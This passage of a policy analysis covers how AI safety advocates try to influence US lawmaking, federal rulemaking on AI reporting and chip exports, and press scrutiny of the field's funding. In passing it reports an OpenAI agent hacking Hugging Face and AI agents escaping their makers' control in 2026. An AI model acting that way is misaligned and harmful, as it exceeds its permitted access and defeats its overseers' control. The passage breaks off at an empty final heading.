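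If this is right, a newcomer can't tell from the meeting whether an office agrees with the proposal or has dismissed the visitor, because staffers behave in much the same way in both cases. The polite staffers Orpheus met could have come from either kind of office.

The essay makes one exception, for advocates who ask for help in moving the Overton window, know what they are doing, and explain how they expect it to work. One commenter went further, saying policymakers usually support slow campaigns to shift opinion, like those of the conservative legal movement, as long as the advocate admits to running one. On that view, the Center for AI Policy was sensible to present its model bill as preparation for a later moment, provided staffers heard that part of the explanation.

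### Policy windows and focusing events

JohnofCharleston takes the theory from the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that "Only a crisis — actual or perceived — produces real change", and puts about 90% confidence in it. The political scientist John Kingdon gives a more careful version in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He describes three mostly separate streams: the problems that officials notice, the proposals that specialists work on, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics change. An advocate with a proposal ready can then bring the three together, but the window usually closes soon.

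Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are one of the things that open policy windows. A focusing event is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and officials and the public learn about it at the same time. *After Disaster* (1997) compared several kinds of disaster and found that they affected policy differently. An organised community of scientists and engineers wanted better earthquake precautions and could use each new earthquake to argue for them. Almost nobody played that role for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief. This supports JohnofCharleston's advice to keep a binder of proposals ready, but it also means that a crisis may change little without an organised group behind it.

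Several large changes don't fit Friedman's sentence. A commenter pointed out that the second Trump administration was making policy well outside the Overton window without any immediate crisis. Kingdon's theory can account for that, because a new administration opens a window by itself. Section 230 doesn't fit either, since the nearest thing to a crisis behind it was a 1995 court ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. 80,000 Hours notes that some windows open after years of accumulating evidence, as happened with smoking. Some crises also produce no law. After a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, the Senate voted down wider background checks for gun buyers.

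JohnofCharleston's examples are all crises that led to big laws, so they can't show how often crises do so. It would be more defensible to claim that policies far outside the window usually need a shock, that an election can supply it, and that most shocks still don't produce big laws. Safety advocates have started to act on the theory anyway. In July 2026, after an OpenAI agent hacked the AI library Hugging Face, Brad Carson and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI led a letter asking President Trump to investigate, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *In the News*.

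Another commenter warned that a crisis may not come until it is too late, which is a further problem for people worried about extinction. The theory is useful to them only if AI causes a smaller disaster first and the public sees it as a warning about AI rather than as an ordinary accident or crime.

### Getting something through without a crisis

Austin Carson (not to be confused with Brad Carson), who runs the Washington nonprofit SeedAI, got a provision into law without the help of a crisis. *How Policy Changes are Effectively Implemented within the US Government* is Austin Carson's short, rambling and very candid talk about how it happened. Since about 2017, the idea had been for the Pentagon to study what could go wrong when several language models interact inside military decision systems that an enemy is trying to disrupt.

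With Representative Ro Khanna's help, Carson tried to attach this to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. The text gave the job to DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. It almost passed, but DARPA objected. Carson learned that the agency avoids questions others have already worked on and dislikes instructions. The second attempt failed too, partly because people still didn't understand the subject. By the third year, the Senate had held its AI Insight Forums, which were closed meetings with outside experts, and congressional offices had begun to think about AI agents. Carson's side changed the text to give the job to a different Pentagon office, and it passed.

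The law then gave that office months to consider the question before acting. Meanwhile, Carson discovered that DARPA had started a programme on the same question without telling anyone at SeedAI. Carson credits the three years of pushing for much of this, but DARPA may well have come to the idea on its own. The account is more useful as a record of mistakes than as evidence that the pushing worked. Someone who already knew about must-pass bills still chose the wrong agency, and fixing that took another two years.

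Carson also says a request has to be a "rifle shot", meaning one specific question or mechanism. By that standard, proposals for a new department to examine AI models in general are still too vague for Congress to use. Carson later discussed "boring" subjects, such as research funding and Congress's own expertise, with Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* in March 2026. These subjects may matter more than the rules that make headlines.

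Finding allies for even a modest bill takes a lot of work. In 2024, Senator Mark Kelly's office wanted a Republican, ideally on the Commerce Committee, to co-lead a bill for a national campaign to teach the public about AI. Wagstaff (2025), a computer scientist who worked on the bill as a Senate fellow, later listed the replies on a slide. One office said no because Kelly wasn't on Commerce. Another was focused on a different AI topic. A third asked whether the bill could cost nothing, and a fourth said it might co-sponsor but didn't want to lead. Senator Mike Rounds eventually agreed to co-lead the bill.

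The refusals on the slide were about committee seats, money and time, not whether teaching people about AI was a good idea, so a better argument for AI literacy would not have addressed any of them. Wagstaff was a technical specialist on a fellowship, like many newcomers, but still found the Republican partner, perhaps because Wagstaff was asking from inside a senator's office.

The way Congress divides work among committees also causes trouble. Representative Bill Foster told a conference in March 2026 that AI policy goes through seven House committees and that Congress has no standing committee for information technology, according to FAR.AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026). Some requests don't need to go to Congress. Serena Booth, a Brown University computer scientist, advised the Senate Banking Committee's Democrats as a fellow. She opens a talk on the lessons of that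 job with the difference between legislation and regulation, and with the agencies that already have rules for AI in finance and consumer protection. A newcomer who drafts a bill for something an agency can already do makes the work much harder than necessary.

### Warnings of an unprecedented future

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now leads the AI Policy Network, has almost the opposite complaint about the safety community. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025) told an audience of researchers and policymakers that many people, including some in the room, had once thought it dangerous even to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people across most intellectual work) with Washington. They feared the idea would speed up the race to build it. As a result, Beall said, many officials still don't know that AGI could arrive soon, or don't believe it.

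Other officials believe AI is dangerous but have given up on stopping it. Beall reported that many of the legislators, officials and industry figures he spoke to were saying "There's nothing we can do to stop this." Unlike JohnofCharleston's policymakers, who are waiting for a better moment, these people think the moment has passed, and a crisis might only confirm their view. They seem to lack a request that looks both useful and possible.

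Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who has served as its head of policy, tried to describe the same conversations from the official's side in the 2025 essay *Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult*. Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with the end of the world. Clark says many people go into AI policy because they think AI could literally end the world, and that they "often don't recognize how completely crazy they sound".

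Clark asks the reader to imagine a senior policymaker's morning. There is a land war in Europe, and prices may rise, which is bad for anyone who has to win an election. The United States and China seem to be heading for conflict, and a classified briefing lists seventeen groups planning attacks. Then an earnest young person with a PhD says that something like a god will arrive in two years, that the speaker's own field is building it, and that everyone may die unless the policymaker deals with it now.

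Unlike the other items on the policymaker's list, the AI warning has no department, no history and no agreed way of telling whether things are getting better. Clark then supposes that the policymaker does everything the visitor asks, and that this prevents or delays a catastrophe that most people had never heard of and most of the rest didn't believe in. The policymaker can't show voters what the policy achieved and may never find out. When the policymaker returns to the visitor for reassurance, the visitor says that these were the minimum steps and that the danger has grown since.

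Clark's point goes further than the usual complaint about jargon or tone. Even a calm, well-presented visitor would still be asking an elected official to work on something that offers no visible reward. The point also suggests, though Clark doesn't spell this out, that newcomers should ask for measures that produce something an official can point to, such as a published test result or a working reporting line, whether or not the catastrophe would have come.

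Clark's message is complicated by the fact that both Clark and the imaginary visitor belong to the field that is building the dangerous thing. Todd raised the natural question while introducing the interview with Carson: if the companies think their product might consume everyone, why are they making it? Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) concludes more harshly that AI companies can propose sweeping policies knowing they probably won't be adopted, and still claim to have warned Washington. Clark asks for sympathy for policymakers, but the essay also gives a company a comfortable explanation for why its warnings have led to so little.

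Clark's pitch was much more ordinary when he prepared to lobby in person. In Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz*, he called the speed of what was coming "the hardest concept to communicate" and said Anthropic planned to tell members that AI products would soon affect their constituents' lives in many more ways. The company also wanted something modest, a federal law requiring AI developers to publish their safety and risk assessment practices.

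### Which mistakes the witnesses name

| Witness | Relationships and reputation | Argument | Constituents | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Carson | Staff are a key audience | Sound and popular ideas can still lose | Voters worry about AI but don't yet vote on it | Leaders can stall a popular bill; early laws are hard to undo |
| JohnofCharleston | A premature request marks the asker as "not serious" | Agreement rarely leads to action | – | Big changes wait for a crisis |
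| Austin Carson | An offended agency can block a provision | – | – | Use a must-pass bill, a narrow request and the right agency |
| Wagstaff | A bill needs a partner in the other party | Refusals had little to do with merit | – | Committee seats and cost matter |
| Beall | The safety community stayed away too long | Many officials haven't heard the case | – | – |
| Jack Clark | Newcomers don't hear how they sound | Officials get no reward for preventing the unprecedented | Uses constituents in the company's own pitch | – |

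The six offer surprisingly little support for the complaint that newcomers overlook constituents. Only Brad Carson develops it, and Clark follows the advice without accusing anyone of ignoring it. None of them describes a newcomer who lost a congressional office's support by talking about humanity when the member cared about the district. They bring up procedure and the limits of argument far more often.

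The witnesses also disagree about facts. JohnofCharleston writes that policymakers at every level have by now heard the safety community's arguments, while Beall, speaking within a few months of that essay, said that many in Washington were unaware. They probably know different people. Offices that handle technology had taken many AI meetings by 2025, but most offices work on other issues.

They also disagree about opponents. JohnofCharleston rejects hidden lobbyists as the explanation for why nothing happens, but Brad Carson says that a few phone calls from a rich company can stop a bill that most members support. Both could be right about different bills. A company has no need to fight a proposal that is unlikely to pass, so a newcomer with a radical idea meets only inertia, and lobbyists appear once a bill has a real chance. Austin Carson advises starting before the industry has a stake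 in the question, because by the time California was debating its AI safety bill SB 1047, investors such as Andreessen Horowitz were already mobilising against it.

That is hard to reconcile with waiting for a crisis, and harder still with Beall's speech, in which he said the country had about a thousand days and proposed a bargain with China and contingency plans for nationalising AI development. By JohnofCharleston's rule, such requests should have marked Beall as "not serious". A former Pentagon official may be able to say things that would discredit a newcomer, which would support the practitioners' view of reputation. But Beall was also giving a speech, and nobody in the audience had to draft a bill afterwards. An advocate can bring a narrow study requirement back every year until it passes. Each request for a licensing system or a treaty uses up more goodwill, so the timing matters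 much more.

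## Testimony from agency officials, and how a federal rule is made

An agency can sometimes impose a binding requirement without waiting for Congress if an existing law gives it the power, which appeals to people who have watched AI bills stall. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of powerful models report to the government, restricted AI chip sales worldwide, and set up an institute to test models. By late 2026, the reporting requirement had never taken effect, Commerce had repealed most of the chip restrictions, and the institute had been renamed twice and had stopped publishing its findings.

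Newcomers' inexperience can't explain much of this, because government officials ran all three projects. Some of the officials who have described what happened spoke anonymously, and others explained themselves only in legal documents. These documents are still useful testimony, because an agency has to explain in them what it believes the law allows it to do and why.

### From statute to final rule

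An agency can regulate only where Congress has given it the power, so a rule starts with a statute. The statute may be decades old and about a different subject. Agency lawyers look for words in it that could support the requirement they want, and draft the rule around those words.

The draft then goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. Under a 1993 executive order, OIRA reviews every rule it considers significant, normally for up to 90 days, and asks other agencies what they think. Outsiders can request a meeting with OIRA during this review, but the agency has usually settled the main choices by then.

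Next the agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites public comments, often for 30 to 60 days. In this procedure, called notice-and-comment rulemaking, officials have to answer the significant points people raise, but they don't count comments as votes. One comment with good evidence about costs can force a change, while officials can answer ten thousand copies of the same letter in a paragraph. The agency revises the text, OIRA reviews it again, and the agency publishes a final rule, which usually takes effect at least 30 days later.

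Congress and the courts can still stop a rule after the agency issues it. The agency must send the rule to both chambers and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and Congress then has 60 days to reject it through a special procedure. People whom the rule harms can also sue. A court may strike the rule down if the agency exceeded its statute, skipped a step or failed to give a reasoned explanation. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, which makes it riskier for an agency to rely on an unclear old law to regulate a new technology.

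Making a federal rule often takes more than a year, so an advocate who wins over an agency in the third year of a president's term may be too late to get a rule finished before the term ends.

### Quicker ways to act

An agency in a hurry can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. Ordinarily the agency needs a good reason, such as an emergency. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the usual notice-and-comment requirement and from most court review. The Commerce Department can therefore change the rules on chip exports very quickly, and the next administration can do the same.

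An executive order is faster still. It is a president's instruction to the agencies, and it can only direct them to use powers they already have. A later president can revoke it with a signature. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and a successor could revoke Trump's own orders, including the one against state AI laws.

Guidance, in which an agency explains how it reads the law, is just as easy to withdraw, but it can last a long time. In 2009 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent time on chips that it wasn't allowed to buy. BIS narrowed this access only in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*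 (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The opinion lasted because for years nobody with the power to change it wanted to badly enough.

### The reporting rule

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed the order that Trump later revoked. Among many other things, it required the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government. The legal power came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for keeping American industry ready to supply the military. One section lets the president demand information from companies in order to study what the industrial base can do.

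BIS sent a one-off compulsory survey to AI developers in January 2024. The permanent version took much longer, and BIS published it as a proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. A company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if, within the next six months, it planned to do either of two things:

- train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations;
- acquire a computing cluster that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, with its machines linked at over 300 gigabits a second.

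A cluster exactly at its threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the other threshold of 10²⁶ operations. After a company notified BIS, the agency would send it questions to answer within 30 days. The questions would have to cover how the company protected its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and what it had found in red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. BIS expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours of work a year.

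The old statute shaped how BIS justified these reports. BIS argued that makers of tanks, missile launchers and surveillance equipment were going to build AI into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and hard to steal. It also said the information would help officials decide whether to stimulate AI development. A safety advocate would instead have defended the reports as an early warning of catastrophe. The list did include tests of whether models could help with biological weapons or replicate themselves, but BIS presented these abilities as dangers for which the defence industry had to prepare.

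The statute also limited what the rule could do. BIS could have asked a company for worrying test results, but nothing in the proposal would have let it stop the company from releasing the model. Nobody tested in court whether a power to study industry covers permanent quarterly reporting.

More than ten of the nearly fifteen months between Biden's order and the next inauguration had passed before the proposal appeared. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, which left BIS 101 days before the inauguration to read them, revise the text, get it through OIRA again and publish it. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a tracker entry based on a copy from mid-November, still listed the rule as unfinished. When Trump revoked the order, the Defense Production Act had not changed, but the instruction behind the rule was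 gone, and Commerce never finished it.

### The chip distribution rule

BIS's chip rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, had a much firmer legal basis because the Export Control Reform Act explicitly authorises Commerce to require licences for exports. BIS issued the framework as an interim final rule that took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office.

The rule sorted countries into tiers. It exempted 18 allies, capped exports to about 120 other countries and barred exports to adversaries such as China and Russia, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights. The public could comment until 15 May 2025, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial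 Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). Companies had to start complying with most of the rule the same day.

Two days before that date, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and several friendly governments had protested it. No company ever had to meet the main requirements, although the rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months.

Someone then asked GAO whether a press release could do this, and GAO took a year to decide. In GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), Commerce's lawyers argued that the press release was only the first step towards a proper repeal. Their wording was inconsistent, since one version said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not final and that the chip rule was still legally in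 effect. But it found that the decision not to enforce the chip rule was final and was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress. The finding did not require Commerce to start enforcing the chip rule.

Commerce finally repealed most of the framework on 19 November 2026, in another interim final rule, and invited comments until January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the changes. The rule removed the controls on model weights, probably the part that mattered most to people worried about stolen AI systems, but kept the worldwide reach of an older rule covering foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. It also added a licence requirement for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, and tightened restrictions on sales to Malaysia, Singapore and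 three other countries.

So in practice, a rule with clear statutory authority lasted no longer than one with doubtful authority. Advocates should wait to see whether anyone enforces a published rule before counting it as a win. But the Export Control Reform Act itself outlasted the change of president, and an administration that had called Biden's chip policy "ill-conceived" used it to write its own new restrictions. Members of both parties want to keep advanced chips from China, and that probably did more to keep some controls in place than their legal form did.

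### Clearance between agencies

In May 2025, Commerce promised a replacement for the framework. It sent a draft to OIRA on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, and no reason appears in the official record, according to BTW Media. The draft would have required American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

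A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected "differing views within the administration" about how to dominate the AI market while protecting national security (Freifeld, 2026). Reuters also described some confusion about what Commerce wanted. On 5 March the department said publicly that its new rules would not resemble Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework, but people who had seen the draft thought it also looked quite burdensome.

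Review by other departments is the part of rulemaking that outsiders can see least. Even if an advocate had persuaded everyone who mattered at Commerce by the end of February, the rule would still have failed two weeks later, after other departments had read it, and the advocate might never have learned who objected. Austin Carson ran into the same problem with a military research agency that disliked a provision about its own work, though he did learn where the objection came from.

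The November rule is a more unusual example, because agencies rarely say that someone else wrote their rules. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and defence staff. BIS did not explain the statement, which may have been meant to share the credit or avoid the blame. Either way, someone who had spent the year getting to know the export control staff at Commerce would have known the wrong people, even though Commerce has the legal authority, signs the rule and enforces it.

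Practitioners advise newcomers to build relationships, and this case makes that advice harder to follow. Newcomers need relationships in whichever department is drafting that month, and an outsider may have no way to find out which one it is. A newcomer with a fellowship inside an agency would have a better chance, because drafts circulate among agencies weeks before the public hears of them.

### An institute without a statute

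Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden's order, and housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. The institute was quick to set up because Congress didn't have to pass a law to create it, but this also meant that no statute fixed its name, duties or budget. The institute tested models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

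The government needed such a body partly because it knew less about AI than about earlier strategic technologies. Ben Buchanan, who was Biden's special adviser on AI, told the podcaster Ezra Klein in March 2025 that AI was more or less the first revolutionary technology the Defense Department had not funded. So officials who want to know what a new model can do have to ask its developer or hire people who can find out.

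In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the new purpose of helping industry, assessing foreign models and keeping other countries from imposing burdensome rules on American companies. It kept much of its old work, including tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the federal government had started saying "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

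Turnover at the top harmed the centre more than its new names did. In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director, then replaced him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction. In a letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that Burns was "ousted just four days into his tenure" and that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

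If Khanna is right, reputation mattered more than skill here, since few people could have been better qualified to test frontier models. But "many believe" is not evidence of what Lutnick or the White House was thinking, and a technical researcher might also have looked like a poor fit for a job that consists largely of dealing with other departments.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Commerce confirmed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A press release from Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) cites reports that the White House forced Fall out too, and that the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. Since Fall's resignation, the director of NIST has also run the centre.

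It also became hard to tell who was in charge. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to those two to ask about reports that someone had told the centre to stop publishing its test findings (Budd, 2026). Khanna, a Democrat, sent much the same complaint to Lutnick in August. In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to work under Kratsios and Cairncross, and a White House official blamed coordination problems, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Reuters was relaying another outlet's anonymous sources, but two former officials later gave the Associated Press a similar account.

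That account, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Critics fear that White House staff will water down its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it attention and money. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

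The British institute suggests that the missing statute doesn't explain all of this. It also began in 2023 without a statute, and in February 2025 the government changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security", yet it has kept a far larger budget than the American centre. A law would have made it harder to rename the American centre or change its duties, and might have required it to publish, but it couldn't have made a president want the results. A bipartisan House proposal from June 2026 would write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), but none of the bills that would give frontier AI a proper regulator has passed.

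### Advice for when governments lose interest

Jess Whittlestone advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* begins with the change between two summits in the same series. Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In early 2025, Paris hosted an AI Action Summit, where Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety."

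Whittlestone sees three ways to respond. Advocates can try to revive interest by giving officials or the public better arguments. This assumes that people would care more if they knew more, which Whittlestone calls reasonable but limited. Advocates can also accept the current level of interest and look for policies that reduce AI risks and also serve a goal the government already has. A government that cares about growth might pay for AI-assisted vaccine research, which would also help against an engineered pathogen. One that cares about security might want to monitor what new models can do. Finally, advocates can draft policies for a time when interest returns, perhaps after an AI accident.

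Whittlestone insists that the other goal in the second approach must be genuine, and warns against using it as a pretext for safety measures. The warning is partly about honesty, but it is also practical, because officials talk to each other and a department that discovers it has been used is unlikely to help again.

The American centre is a fair test of this approach, since it survived a hostile change of administration by serving national security and innovation as well as safety. However, its results are no longer public, a drawback that Whittlestone doesn't discuss. When a programme exists to serve someone else's goal, that person decides what to do with its results. Advocates who follow this advice might therefore ask at the start for an agreement to publish results, while they still have something to offer.

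Whittlestone was right that interest would return. After AI agents escaped their makers' control several times in 2026, Trump asked the leading companies that September to sign a voluntary safety pact built on "tremendous self-policing". His administration has not said how it will check whether they comply. This is a poor result for the strategy of preparing proposals and waiting for a crisis, because the proposals had existed for years and the White House chose the one that required the least of the companies.

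### Relying on one president's order

Some people in the safety community now think it was a mistake to put so much effort into Biden's order. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy has objected that an order can't have co-sponsors from the other party, and has argued that going around legislators who had said no would predictably backfire. He also thought the order would achieve too little, because reporting alone would not have kept a dangerous model off the market. In his view, real protection needed further laws, which the order made harder to pass.

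A commenter replied to Green-Lowe that hardly anyone expected Congress to act soon, so people who thought time was short took what they could get. The commenter also thought the order did some good even without follow-up, because a company that has to report bad results has a reason to avoid them, and because the order made regulating AI training a respectable subject.

The reply is right about the Congress of the time, but it is harder to say how much harm the order did. Trump revoked it at once, but his administration kept the testing centre, and his own order of June 2026 gave AI security work to agencies including the Treasury and the National Security Agency. This fits Green-Lowe's view that Republicans disliked Biden's name on the policy more than its content. It also fits the view that the incidents of 2026 forced the administration to act, whatever it thought of Biden.

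The argument about whether to use an executive order may also be too broad, because the parts of Biden's order fared so differently. BIS sent out its compulsory survey 88 days after he signed the order and got its answers, which no later president could take back. The testing institute was working within months, and some of its staff and methods outlasted two changes of name. The reporting rule needed about two years under a supportive administration and had less than fifteen months. Advocates who have to rely on a president could reasonably ask first for whatever an agency can finish before the next election, and take slower measures to Congress, even if Congress is likely to reject them.

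## Press investigations of the safety community's money and placements

Practitioners who warn about reputation are usually thinking of how one visitor comes across to one office. But newcomers also share the safety community's reputation, which reporters have done a lot to shape since 2023. A staffer who has never met anyone from the community may already have read that a billionaire funds it or that it serves Anthropic's interests.

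### The Horizon fellows

Much of this scrutiny began in October 2023 with Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which examined the Horizon Institute and its funding. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, got most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first cohort. By the time the article came out, its money funded more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in government.

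Several of the dozen people were very well placed, though the group was a tiny share of official Washington. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young were the majority leader's main lieutenants on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

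Politico also found close ties between Open Philanthropy and two AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, an Open Philanthropy programme officer sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to the company's president.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, and called the arrangement a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, suspected that paying fellows through Horizon hid the source of the money. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown, feared that Congress would act on AI only once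 and would focus on speculative dangers when it did. Raji and Venkatasubramanian both wanted Congress to address present harms instead, so they were competing with the safety community for the same staffers' time.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursues no policy goals, does not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and does not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the funder had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document that invited candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said no particular worldview was necessary. Zwetsloot did not answer when asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Both men pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association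 for the Advancement of Science, neither of which Politico quoted, also fund congressional fellows.

Zwetsloot gave a fuller defence the next month in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows and host offices choose each other after about ten weeks of part-time training, and Horizon refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes. The magazine named two other Horizon donors, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Zwetsloot's examples of fellows' work included auditing AI tools for equity, the kind of present-day problem Raji wanted more people to work on.

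These answers address whether anyone tells the fellows what to do, but not who applies. If the fellowship mostly attracts people who already share a donor's worries, the donor can change what a senator hears without ever speaking to a fellow. Neither side offered figures on what the fellows believed. Senators who were already leading on AI also had more reason than their colleagues to want an AI fellow, so their interest in AI could have led to the placements rather than resulted from them.

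The offices said their fellows had little independent power. Heinrich's office said senior aides always supervised its fellow. Young's office said its fellow had limited involvement in AI policy and was mainly helping with a biotechnology commission. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan.

Politico's best evidence of an attempt to influence Congress concerned Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, not a Horizon fellow. RAND, a think tank, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in spring 2023. That April, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people in another policy network. He said about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already received it, and asked the people he emailed to keep the document and its attribution off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal wasn't final. Sending staffers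 draft policy is ordinary advocacy, and Orpheus's contacts kept asking for it, but the request for secrecy made Alstott's email look like something worse.

Other outlets simplified the story as they retold it. Within days, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a Fortune newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", although Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reused Stretton's quotation and Horizon's reply. A staffer who has read three such articles may therefore have seen the results of only one investigation.

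If a network of advisers did take over Washington, its control was brief. Congress has still not passed a licensing law. The year after its investigation, Politico reported that a campaign led by IBM and Meta was gaining the upper hand in AI lobbying. Representative Ted Lieu, who had said he was "freaked out" by frontier models in 2023, now said that fear wasn't enough and that he would need to know what specific harm a law was meant to prevent.

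### Regulatory capture

Raji's worry about licensing is a version of an old charge, regulatory capture, in which an industry or a few companies in it get rules written for their own benefit. Two years later, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the same charge, though he wanted much less regulation than Raji did. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark and also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

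Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed to SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols but exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Levine had similarly argued in 2023 that rules for frontier models would burden the companies with the most money.

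The exemption addresses the concern about start-ups well, but only part of the concern about competition. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year at the time. A rival with $600 million would have had to meet the same duties with less than a tenth of the income, and the cost of writing and publishing a safety protocol doesn't shrink in proportion. On the other hand, Clark publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", which is odd if Anthropic wanted rules that shut out competitors, since licensing would have protected the leading companies far better than a duty to publish.

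The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left the White House. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) reports that Sacks predicted a federal AI agency would resemble the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, with models waiting in line while China moved ahead. Amodei said that whether a regulation helps big companies depends on what is in it. Kahn mostly took Amodei's side, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them.

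Neither man can prove what Anthropic's motives are, and a rule can be good for the public even if the company that asked for it also benefits. Newcomers still get drawn into the quarrel about the company. Someone from a nonprofit that asks for safety tests may never have dealt with Anthropic. But if the nonprofit shares donors with Anthropic's friends, an office that believes Sacks can easily explain the request as an attempt to help Anthropic.

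### OpenAI's subpoenas

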